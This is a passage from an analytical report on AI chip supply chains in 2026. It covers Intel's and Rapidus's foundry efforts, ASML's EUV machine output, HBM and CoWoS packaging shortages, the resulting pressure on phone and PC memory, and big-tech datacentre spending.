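### Intel

Unlike most challengers, Intel has a large product business of its own to fill its fabs. It makes its own processors on its newest node, 18A, and can improve yields on those before outside customers depend on it. Its foundry division still had an operating loss of about $13 billion in 2024. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion, but that money came from grants it had already awarded.

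In November 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had signed its first outside customer for 18A. Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, reported that the unnamed customer will use 18A-P, an improved version that entered small-batch trial production in June. The Japanese designer Socionext had already said in August that it would use 18A-P, and Intel didn't explain why the new customer counts as the first. Reports have also linked Apple to the process, but neither Apple nor Intel has confirmed a deal. 박 (2026), in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*, pointed out that Intel has not disclosed the new contract's volume or timing. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a fab's capacity it will use.

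Besides a lack of demand, Intel now has a shortage of capacity. It ran out after cancelling fabs in three countries, according to James (2026), in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*. It now plans to spend more on capacity, and Shilov (2026), in *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*, reported on 4 December that some customers were considering buying shares or paying in advance to secure capacity. Prepayment would move some of the cost of a half-empty fab from Intel to the customer. Intel says it doesn't need the money, and no customer has announced such a deal.

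Intel may win AI work sooner in packaging than in making chips. Microsoft has said it will use Intel's packaging technology, EMIB, for chips that Microsoft designs itself, in a deal separate from the 18A-P contract. Wei said in July that he welcomed the alternative because TSMC's limited packaging capacity was holding back its customers. If Intel's packaging business succeeds, TSMC could therefore sell more wafers.

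### Rapidus and Terafab

Rapidus, founded in 2022, is Japan's attempt to build a leading-edge foundry almost from nothing, with technology from IBM. The government had given it ¥2.6 trillion by June 2026, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). That is about TSMC's current quarterly capital spending. The government plans to provide another ¥400 billion by fiscal 2029, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026).

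Rapidus has run a pilot line in Hokkaido since April 2025 and has made a 2-nanometre prototype. It still plans to begin mass production between October 2027 and March 2028. In July it had about 60 potential customers, but none had committed to buying in volume, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). In October it announced 17 partners to help customers design chips, which is useful but doesn't provide the orders needed to fill a fab.

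Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at Omdia, thinks Rapidus could serve customers whose orders are too small or too low a priority to get capacity at TSMC. That seems realistic, and it would give Japan a domestic supplier, but such customers are unlikely to include the companies that buy accelerators by the million.

Terafab is at an even earlier stage. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wants it to make chips for cars, humanoid robots and datacentres in space. Intel joined in April. TSMC's condition is that it must run any shared plant, but a week before Wei's October call Musk had said that his own companies would build and operate Terafab and that TSMC could sublease part of it. *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기* (박, 2026) describes Musk's plan to start with standard machines, modify them to work faster and build custom ones wherever production gets stuck. People in the industry worry that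 a partner would be teaching a customer to become a competitor, though Wei did not give that as the reason for TSMC's condition.

If Musk's companies run Terafab with their own process, they will need the same five to seven years as anyone else. If Intel supplies the process, the plant could give Intel the volume it needs. If TSMC runs it, there will be more chips and another site in Texas, but no second supplier.

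### Will the concentration last?

The argument that TSMC's lead will last rests mostly on its scale. Its high volume improves yield, lowers the cost of each die and pays for the next node. The current boom has so far increased its lead. Even if Samsung had doubled its foundry revenue in the second quarter and TSMC's had stayed the same, TSMC's market share would still have been 68%. Capacity for 2027 and 2028 also depends largely on fabs that companies are already building, and most of the leading-edge ones are TSMC's.

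Subsidies can keep a challenger in business, but they can't directly raise its yield. AI customers may be able to help more, because the die makes up so little of the price of their products. In the example above, the weak challenger would have to charge about $220 more per die than the leader just to cover its depreciation. For a $30,000 accelerator with two dies, that adds $440, or about 1.5% of the price. Even if running costs doubled the gap, Nvidia or Google could pay it without much trouble. They have stayed away because of the risk that a chip arrives late or performs worse, which would cost them far more than $440. That risk becomes easier to accept when TSMC can't supply the wafers at all.

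A real second source for some AI chips by 2030 therefore looks plausible, though TSMC looks very likely to still make most accelerators then. Samsung is the most likely second source, with Intel close behind if its new customer is large. Samsung's chances depend on whether its yields in Taylor hold up on large dies in 2027. Even if they do, a challenger relying on orders that TSMC couldn't fill would be badly exposed to a slump, because TSMC would have spare capacity again and customers without binding contracts could return to it just as the challenger's new fabs opened.

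## Why does every leading-edge fab depend on a handful of toolmakers?

Samsung, Intel and Rapidus compete with TSMC for customers, but all four buy most of their machines from the same five companies. These are ASML in the Netherlands, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the US, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. ASML matters most, because nobody else sells the machines that print the finest layers of a chip. If ASML can't make enough of them, a new foundry or a customer with more money won't increase the supply of leading-edge chips.

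### How an EUV machine prints a pattern

A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of a circuit onto a wafer. The narrowest line it can print in one exposure is roughly k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the process and can't go below 0.25. If k is 0.3, the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, with a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, can print lines about 43 nm wide. Standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an NA of 0.33, can print lines about 12 nm wide. Fabs can print finer lines with DUV by splitting one layer into several exposures, but each extra exposure takes time and can add defects.

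EUV light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, is hard to make. Enverus, an energy data company, describes a laser that fires at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the first pulses spread a droplet into the right shape and the last one hits it hard enough to make it give off EUV light.

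Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors from dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Even a very good mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. After ten reflections less than 3% is left, which is why the source has to be so powerful.

The mask is also a mirror, with the circuit drawn on it in a material that absorbs the light. More mirrors shrink the reflected image to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer, which is coated with light-sensitive photoresist. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions as the machine scans an area of 26 by 33 mm. The wafer then shifts and the machine scans the next area, repeating this dozens of times per wafer. Each layer has to line up with the ones below to within about 3 nm. By Patel's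 count, a wafer of 3-nanometre chips goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, about 20 of which use EUV.

### Why only ASML sells one

Researchers in Japan printed the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers began paying US national laboratories to develop the technology. ASML joined the effort soon afterwards and shipped two research machines in 2006, but their light sources were far too weak for a factory. Chipmakers only began making chips in volume with EUV around 2019, more than thirty years after the first images.

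Few companies could afford to wait that long. Nikon built prototypes and gave up, and Canon invested elsewhere. ASML had a profitable DUV business and customers willing to share the risk. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23% of the company and put €1.38 billion into its research. ASML then bought Cymer, the San Diego company that makes the light source, and later a quarter of Zeiss's chip optics business.

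A competitor today would therefore have to replace ASML's suppliers as well as ASML. Patel says each machine has 18 mirrors and guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss, all very specialised, work on them. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in many planeloads and reassembles it, which takes months.

### How many machines ASML plans to make

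In its July results, ASML (2026) gave these plans for standard EUV machines, which it calls low-NA, and for immersion DUV machines. The company stated the increases as percentages, so the later numbers are approximate.

| | Low-NA EUV machines | Immersion DUV machines | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 130 | company guidance |
| 2027 | 85 | 170 | planned |
| 2028 | 110 | 220 | under study |

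The machines are also getting faster. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said on the July earnings call that 30% more EUV machines in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity, because ASML will ship a better mix of models. Customers can also buy upgrades for machines they already own. ASML's existing cleanrooms are enough for both 30% increases, according to Benzinga's transcript of the call, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

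By July, orders covered nearly all of the EUV machines planned for 2027, and ASML had a significant number of orders for 2028. Dassen thought at the time that 85 machines would roughly balance supply and demand in 2027. But by October, Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive, was saying that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that ASML was looking for ways to make more machines, especially from 2028. Some customers wanted to order for 2029 and even 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, but the new site won't help much before the end of the decade.

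ASML's outlook for 2030 is even more out of date. Its target is still €44–60 billion in annual sales, as summarised in Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary*, but it now expects to reach the bottom of that range in 2026, with sales of €44–45 billion, up from €32.7 billion in 2025. ASML will revise its long-term view on 10 June 2027.

Published prices for EUV machines differ. Patel puts a standard one at $300–400 million. Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) gives up to $400 million for the newer High-NA type. Techzine's *TSMC: Faster chips without a new ASML machine* (2026) reports that High-NA machines cost twice as much as standard ones, which would put a standard one at about $200 million. Patel was partly looking ahead to 2028 prices, so his range is probably too high for machines shipping now.

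ASML could probably charge more. Patel says the company has never raised prices faster than its machines have improved, and its gross margin of 57.5% in the third quarter was well below TSMC's. Dassen said in July that the shortage gave ASML more flexibility on pricing, though long order times delay any effect.

### High-NA EUV

High-NA machines use the same light with an NA of 0.55. With k still at 0.3, the narrowest line falls from about 12 nm to 7 nm. A fab can then print some patterns in one exposure that would take two or more on a standard machine.

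The drawback is that a High-NA machine exposes only half of the 26 by 33 mm area that earlier EUV machines expose at a time. Accelerator dies often come close to that full size, so a fab would have to print each one in two halves and join them precisely, which the industry calls stitching. ASML and its customers want to solve this by replacing today's 6-inch masks with 12-inch ones. ASML thinks the change could raise the machines' output by up to 40%, according to 박 and 황 (2026), in *中은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'[종합]*. Mask makers, inspection companies and design software firms would also have to change their products.

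Intel installed the first commercial High-NA machine in Oregon in 2024 and now uses the technology for some layers of its 18A laptop processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel can print those layers on either type of machine with matching yields, so it gains experience without depending on the new one. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to use High-NA for memory from 2028.

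TSMC spent years playing down High-NA EUV, and *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV* (van Gerven, 2026) describes its September commitment as a major shift. TSMC plans to start using High-NA in volume production in 2030, at first with current masks (TSMC, 2026). TSMC and ASML want a pilot line for 12-inch masks by 2031 and machines ready for production by 2033. TSMC's A13 node, due in 2029 and aimed mainly at AI chips, will still use standard EUV. Wei said in October that High-NA would be mature by 2030 and its cost suitable for volume production, and denied that adopting it later than competitors would put TSMC at a disadvantage.

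That seems reasonable for a company that makes so many large dies. Accelerators are often too large for the smaller exposure area, though laptop processors and memory dies fit easily. High-NA will therefore have little effect on the number of AI chips the world can make before 2030.

### The other toolmakers and material suppliers

Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron sell most of the machines that deposit thin films on the wafer and etch patterns into them. The three companies compete, so none has ASML's position. But a fab spends months tuning a step to a particular machine, and it can't easily swap in another company's model once production has started.

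Some of the smaller markets are more concentrated. Tokyo Electron has about 90% of the market for the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it after exposure, and every EUV machine needs one beside it. KLA has more than half of the market for inspection and measurement. Lasertec, a much smaller Japanese company, is the only seller of machines that inspect patterned masks using EUV light. A fab would print any undetected flaw in a mask each time it used that mask, possibly on thousands of wafers.

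Japan is also strong in materials. Japanese companies make around 90% of the world's advanced photoresists, and four of them, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm, make most of the world's supply. Hoya and AGC make nearly all the blank plates for EUV masks. Shin-Etsu and Sumco supply about half of all silicon wafers. These are rough industry figures, and shares of revenue understate how much a fab depends on its suppliers. Photoresist is a small part of a wafer's cost, but a fab can't print anything without it, and it is hard to stockpile because it spoils within months.

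### From a gigawatt to machines

The table below shows a step-by-step estimate of how many EUV machines are needed to make the chips for an AI datacentre that draws 1 GW in total. An exposure here means one wafer going through an EUV machine for one layer.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 2,000 watts of site power each | 500,000 |
| Logic dies | two per accelerator | 1 million |
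| Logic wafers | 60 dies per wafer, 70% yield | 23,800 |
| EUV exposures for logic | 20 per wafer | 476,000 |
| Memory dies | eight stacks of 12 per accelerator | 48 million |
| Memory wafers | 300 good dies per wafer | 160,000 |
| EUV exposures for memory | five per wafer | 800,000 |
| Machine-years | 75 wafers an hour, 90% of the time | 2.2 |

One EUV machine running at that rate handles about 591,000 exposures a year, so the site needs 0.8 machine-years for its logic dies and nearly 1.4 for its memory. Memory needs more because the site uses so many memory wafers, even though each has few EUV layers. It will probably need even more machine time in future, because memory makers are replacing DUV steps with EUV in their newer products. At eight EUV layers per memory wafer, the site's total rises from 2.2 to 3 machine-years.

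Changing the yield of the logic dies and the number of EUV layers on each logic wafer gives the following machine-years per gigawatt, with memory unchanged:

| Logic yield | 20 layers | 25 layers | 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 70% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Patel's published estimate is higher, at about 2 million exposures, or 3.5 machine-years, for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. He counts 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 for memory. The first table uses his assumptions of 20 EUV layers, 75 wafers an hour and 90% running time, and his totals imply roughly five layers per memory wafer.

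The two estimates nearly agree on memory, so the difference is mostly in logic. If all of Patel's 3-nanometre wafers went into a million accelerator dies, each wafer would give only 18 good dies, a yield of 30%, which is implausibly low for a node that has been in production for years. His figure more likely includes the central processors and networking chips in the same racks, which the table leaves out. His 3.5 is probably closer to what a real datacentre needs, and 2.2 is a minimum for the accelerators alone. Both would fall if each accelerator drew more power without using more silicon, because a gigawatt would power fewer accelerators.

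The speed of the machines is more uncertain than any of these. Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year* assumes 230 wafers an hour, which would cut the table's 2.2 machine-years to 0.7. But that is close to a rated speed, and real fabs are slower because many of their machines are older models and they often expose wafers for longer than the rated speed allows, since too little light leaves random gaps in the pattern. Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is a better guess for the average machine today, though it may be too low for 2030. ASML is working on a 1,000-watt light source that could raise output per machine by about 50% around 2030, according to Finalboss' *ASML’s 1,000W EUV claim could lift wafers/hour by ~50%*, though the source is weak and the date is uncertain.

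### Will tools limit AI chips by 2030?

Patel expects ASML to become the main constraint on AI compute by 2028 or 2029, after shortages of packaging, power and datacentres ease. Fabs used to make room for AI chips by shifting capacity away from phone and PC chips, but he thinks they have little left to shift.

EUV machines last for many years, so output in 2030 depends on all the machines in use, not just the ones ASML sells that year. Patel put the number already installed at 250 to 300. Starting from 275, and adding 65, 85 and 110 machines for 2026 to 2028 and another 110 in 2029, the world would have about 645 at the beginning of 2030 if fabs retired none. That would be enough for the following number of gigawatts of new AI chips a year:

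| Share of EUV capacity used for AI | 2.2 machine-years per GW | 3.5 machine-years per GW |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 100 GW | 60 GW |
| Half | 150 GW | 90 GW |
| All | 290 GW | 180 GW |

Patel puts the ceiling at 200 GW a year, with about 700 EUV machines used only for AI. He compares this with the goal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 GW a year. One company could manage that. If Google and Anthropic each wanted as much, as Patel expects, the three would together need 156 GW a year, which would take more than half of all EUV capacity even on the lower estimate of machines per gigawatt.

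At Patel's $50 billion per gigawatt, even the smallest figure in the table would cost $3 trillion a year, several times what the industry spends now, and 150 GW would cost $7.5 trillion. Unless AI spending grows to that scale by 2030, a lack of money will limit new capacity before a shortage of EUV machines does.

ASML has also raised its plans faster than Patel expected. In March he thought it would make 80 machines in 2027 and just over 100 a year by the end of the decade, even with a very aggressive expansion. Four months later ASML was planning about 85 for 2027 and studying 110 for 2028. Patel may still be right that ASML's suppliers were slow to believe in the boom, but they seem able to speed up once they do.

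Even if buyers have the money, higher prices won't produce more EUV machines quickly, because Zeiss would still need time to train people and make more mirrors. At $350 million each and ten years of use, the 3.5 machine-years needed to make the chips for a $50 billion datacentre cost about $120 million, or 0.25% of the total, so AI companies could easily pay double.

A shortage of ASML's machines looks more likely in 2027 and 2028 than in 2030, because the company has less time to respond. Even then, the effect on AI may be modest. If half of the 85 machines planned for 2027 go to AI chips and their memory, they can add 12–19 GW to yearly output once running. ASML's customers may also be overstating what they need, as TSMC's customers do.

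TSMC has become slightly more cautious about its own supply. In July Huang said on TSMC's earnings call that he did not foresee any bottlenecks to its expansion plans. In October he acknowledged that equipment supply was tight, according to the transcript 张 published. He said TSMC had been preparing with its suppliers well in advance, and did not say that any fab would be late.

The two statements are compatible because TSMC makes its plans with its toolmakers, and can meet those plans yet still have too few machines to fill every customer's order. TSMC is also one of ASML's largest customers and orders machines years ahead. Samsung, Intel and Rapidus have less certain orders from chip customers, which makes it harder for them to commit to machines so early. A long queue at ASML would make it harder still for any of them to become the second source that TSMC's customers want.

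## Which parts of an AI chip are in shortest supply?

In late 2026 the scarcest part of an AI accelerator is its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Until early 2025 the main shortage was in packaging, the step that joins the memory to the logic dies. The logic dies were easier to get, though 3-nanometre wafers have also become scarce this year. A manufacturer needs all three to finish a chip.

### How CoWoS joins the parts

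A lithography machine can print at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres, in one exposure. The industry calls this the reticle limit. Nvidia's H100 die, at 814 square millimetres, nearly fills it. A designer that wants much more computing power in one package therefore has to use several dies. If the dies sat in separate packages, signals between them would have to cross centimetres of circuit board, which is slow and uses a lot of power.

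CoWoS puts the dies almost edge to edge on an interposer, a thin layer of wiring. Each stack of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, has 2,048 data connections, far more than a circuit board has room for. TSMC first makes the interposer on a separate wafer. It places tested logic dies and memory stacks on top, joins them to the wiring with thousands of tiny solder bumps, and fills the gaps with resin. Then it cuts the wafer into packages and mounts each on a substrate, a base with contacts large enough for a normal circuit board.

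Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large dies using CoWoS-L, a newer version of CoWoS packaging that has small silicon bridges only where dies need dense wiring. Early yields were poor. Epoch AI puts the price of CoWoS-L at about $17,000 per packaging wafer, compared with $12,000 for the older version.

In October Wei said that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the reticle limit and developing versions of nine and 14 times, according to 张. Five times the limit is about 4,300 square millimetres. A 300 mm wafer has room for at most 16 packages of that size, or five at 14 times the limit, and fewer in practice because rectangles don't fill a circle. Packaging capacity can therefore grow quickly without producing many more accelerators. To keep costs down, TSMC is also developing a version that uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers.

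### Why HBM uses so much silicon

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones, PCs and servers. The manufacturer etches holes through each DRAM die, fills them with copper and grinds the die down to a few hundredths of a millimetre thick. It then stacks eight or 12 of these dies on a base die that handles communication with the processor.

Micron said in 2024 that HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, took about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DDR5 memory for the same number of bits. The copper connections and wider interface take up space on every die, and faults in stacking waste some dies. If each layer has a 99% chance of being added without a fault, about 89% of 12-layer stacks will work, compared with 92% of eight-layer stacks.

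Moving wafers from ordinary memory to HBM therefore reduces total memory output. If a company moves 10% of its DRAM wafers to HBM at Micron's ratio, it loses 10% of its ordinary memory output and gains HBM equal to about 3% of its former output.

### How much of each input AI uses

Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic output (wafers at 3 to 5 nanometres). It multiplied its estimates of how many chips each company made by the silicon, packaging and memory in each type of chip. It then divided the totals by world supply at the time when manufacturers would have used those parts, typically two months or more before the sale.

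Hardly any of these quantities are public. Epoch AI estimates the supply of logic wafers from TSMC's revenue and an assumed price per wafer, and CoWoS capacity from analysts' reports. For HBM, it uses Micron's figure for the whole market, $35 billion in 2025. To account for the uncertainty, it ran the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible values.

A fuller version of the study gives slightly lower shares: about 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic. The logic share is lower mostly because of a larger estimate of supply, about 3.8 million wafers instead of 3.2–3.5 million. Both versions imply that the four companies used roughly 400,000 wafers.

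Other estimates are close to Epoch AI's. For example, TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM at 68% in 2025, and Epoch AI put it at 69%. But Epoch AI takes some of its CoWoS capacity figures from the same firms it uses to check its estimates, so the agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems.

A large share also doesn't prove a shortage. HBM goes almost entirely into AI chips, so the biggest AI chip designers would buy most of it even in a glut. The changes from quarter to quarter say more:

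| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Four designers' share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging was the tightest input around the start of 2025, when the four companies were using practically all of the capacity. TSMC then raised capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 over the year, and the share used by the four companies fell. Meanwhile, Nvidia moved to chips with far more memory. The B300, from late 2025, has 288 GB of HBM, compared with 80 GB in the H100.

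Part of the rise in the HBM share came from US export controls, which removed Chinese buyers who had been stockpiling. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) also reports that all three HBM makers were effectively sold out, so the shortage was real. Quarterly figures are less reliable than annual totals, because a small timing error moves chips from one quarter to the next. In late November 2026, the data still went only to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

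Spending followed the same pattern. In its cost study, Epoch AI estimated how much the four companies spent on each kind of component:

| Component | Share of spending, first quarter of 2024 | Share of spending, fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 9–10% |

If only the cost of memory is uncertain, memory's share of component spending in late 2025 was between 60% and 67%. If the errors in every estimate push the share in the same direction, it could have been anywhere from 54% to 73%, which overlaps with the 42–62% range calculated the same way for early 2024. The share still very likely rose, because the amount of memory in each chip grew so much. Total component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

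### Why expanding the wrong input adds nothing

Suppose an accelerator needs two logic dies, one of the 15 places on a packaging wafer, and eight memory stacks of 12 dies each. In one quarter, its designer can get 3 million logic dies, 80,000 packaging wafers and 96 million memory dies. There are enough logic dies for 1.5 million accelerators and enough packaging wafers for 1.2 million, but memory limits output to 1 million.

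| Change | Logic, million | Packaging, million | Memory, million | Accelerators made, million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% more logic dies | 2.25 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% more packaging | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% more memory dies | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Stacks of eight dies instead of 12 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

With 50% more logic dies, the designer makes no more accelerators and has 2.5 million dies left over, or $1.2 billion of unused silicon at the $476 per good die calculated earlier. With 50% more memory, it makes only 20% more accelerators, because packaging then becomes the limit.

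Using shorter memory stacks eases the shortage as much as producing more memory would, and it requires no additional wafers. Each accelerator then has a third less memory, so a large model has to be spread over more accelerators. But a shorter stack keeps all its connections to the processor, so it can supply data just as fast.

### What was scarcest in 2026?

All three inputs were in short supply in 2026. In January TSMC told analysts that its wafer supply, not electricity, was the main bottleneck for AI, according to the Chinese summary in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In July it said packaging was also still short (Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*).

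The packaging shortage seems to have eased since. TrendForce expected the gap between CoWoS supply and demand to narrow from about 20% early in the year to 10% by the end, as reported by techsoda, in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. It expected capacity to reach 120,000–140,000 wafers a month by then, while the reports that Epoch AI uses put it at 90,000–110,000. These capacity estimates differ so much that the size of the gap can only be approximate.

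The supply of logic chips tightened because AI designers are moving to a node that phone makers also want. Nvidia's Rubin, for example, is made on a 3-nanometre process, unlike Blackwell. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world made about 1.4 million 3-nanometre wafers in 2025. If the four designers' 400,000 wafers had all been at that node, they would have taken up more than a quarter of the supply, and twice as many would have taken up more than half. Apple probably used more 3-nanometre wafers that year than the four designers combined.

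TSMC's new 3-nanometre fabs won't start volume production until 2027 and 2028. Until then, AI chip designers can get more wafers mainly by outbidding phone and PC companies. They can't get more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) this way, because almost all of it already goes to AI.

The best evidence that memory remained the tightest input is that Nvidia has reportedly been trying to use less of it. Wang (2026) reported in August that the company had asked for more eight-layer stacks for Rubin (*Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). For Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, Nvidia had announced up to 1 terabyte of memory per GPU. 권 (2026) reported that it has since tested samples with 192 and 256 GB, less than the 288 GB in today's Rubin (*HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*). Wang (2026) reported in September that Rubin Ultra was moving to eight-layer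 stacks (*Nvidia shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*).

Nvidia had not settled the final design in August, and shorter stacks also run cooler and are easier to package. But SK Hynix said on its October earnings call that customers were choosing shorter stacks to build more accelerators from a limited supply, and that they wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Buyers often ask for more than they need in a shortage, but even a heavily discounted figure leaves a bigger gap than TrendForce's 10% for packaging.

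### The three HBM makers

SK Hynix made an operating profit of $62.8 billion in the third quarter, or 80% of its revenue (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). This profit exceeded TSMC's entire revenue in the same quarter. The figure covers all of SK Hynix's memory, including ordinary DRAM and the flash chips (NAND) used for storage.

SK Hynix led the HBM market for years, but the brokerage Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook it in HBM revenue in the third quarter, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. In mid-2025 Micron, the smallest of the three, earned nearly $2 billion a quarter in HBM revenue, about a fifth of the market.

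Buyers are now signing contracts for memory years ahead. SK Hynix has signed agreements with 14 customers, usually for five years, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The customers pay deposits, and prices can move within an agreed range. The company says its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that includes orders it is still negotiating. It has also agreed HBM volumes and prices for 2027 but has not published the prices.

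The price of ordinary memory now strongly influences the price of HBM. If HBM needs three times the wafer area per bit, a manufacturer has to charge at least three times as much per bit to earn the same revenue from a wafer. By August, DRAM and NAND costs had more than quadrupled in a year, according to the market research firm IDC (2026). HBM buyers therefore have to pay much more to stop manufacturers from switching wafers back to ordinary memory.

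SK Hynix is expanding more slowly than its customers would like. Its M15X plant in Cheongju, which will add HBM4 output, should reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and its first fab in Yongin will follow. The company plans to spend significantly more in 2027 and to double its memory capacity within five years. Doubling in five years means growth of about 15% a year, while the company expects the DRAM market to grow by around 25% in 2027. Finer processes can make up some of the difference by fitting more bits on each wafer, but SK Hynix says this is getting harder. It expects the shortage to last until 2030.

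The company is also protecting itself against a slump. It will build the shells of new fabs early, but open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. Memory makers have often built too much in good years and lost money afterwards. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines, including the EUV machines.

Samsung and Micron are also building new capacity. At the end of 2025, Samsung was planning to open a fifth production line at Pyeongtaek in 2028, and Micron expected the first wafers from a new fab in Idaho in mid-2027. Even if those dates hold, neither site will add much memory before 2028.

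### What the shortage does to phones and computers

AI also takes memory that could go directly into phones and PCs. AI servers need large amounts of ordinary DRAM as well as HBM, and datacentres store data on NAND drives. IDC estimates that AI orders and long-term supply deals now tie up about half of the world's DRAM and NAND capacity (reported in Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, Android Authority, December).

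| IDC's figures | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped, million | 1,270 | about 1,090 | 953 |
| PCs shipped, million | about 296 | 255 | 227 |
| Average smartphone price | about $455 | about $585 | $682 |
| Smartphones under $200, million | 533 | 285 | 180 |

(The approximate figures follow from IDC's percentage changes.) The 2027 total would be the first below a billion phones since 2012. The cheapest models are affected most, because memory makes up more of their cost and their makers have little profit to give up. Shipments of phones under $100 had already fallen by almost 60% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

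Some of those buyers are paying more instead of going without. On IDC's figures, the number of phones costing $200 or more rises from about 740 million to 800 million in 2026, presumably because many models that used to cost less now cost at least that much. Phone makers' total revenue grows by 1.9% in 2027.

IDC has repeatedly pushed back its forecast of when the memory shortage will ease. Its *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) warned that the effects could last well into 2027. By December 2026, IDC expected no relief before the second half of 2028, with new capacity going to AI and servers first. IDC doesn't expect PC sales to rebound even if AI demand cools (Hunt, 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now?*).

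Falling phone sales probably free very few 3-nanometre wafers for AI. Android phones account for about 90% of the units that IDC expects the market to lose in 2027, and cheap Android phones use older nodes. IDC expects Apple, whose newest phones use leading-edge chips, to ship only 2.8% fewer phones.

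## How much is being spent on datacentres now, and by whom?

Most of the memory that phone makers can't get goes to datacentres run by a few American companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and they expect to spend $720–740 billion in the full year. Some of that money goes on things other than datacentres, and the total leaves out some very large datacentres that these companies will use but other investors are paying to build.

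### The four biggest spenders

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the four companies' spending every quarter. All amounts here are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 118% | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 114% | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about 30% | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
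| Meta | 34.9 | 80% | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | 84% | 640 or more | 720–740 |

(Microsoft's growth rate is calculated from the other figures.) Spending guidance rose through most of the year. In January Meta planned to spend $115–135 billion. By July the range was $130–145 billion (Meta, 2026), and in October Meta raised the lower end to $135 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

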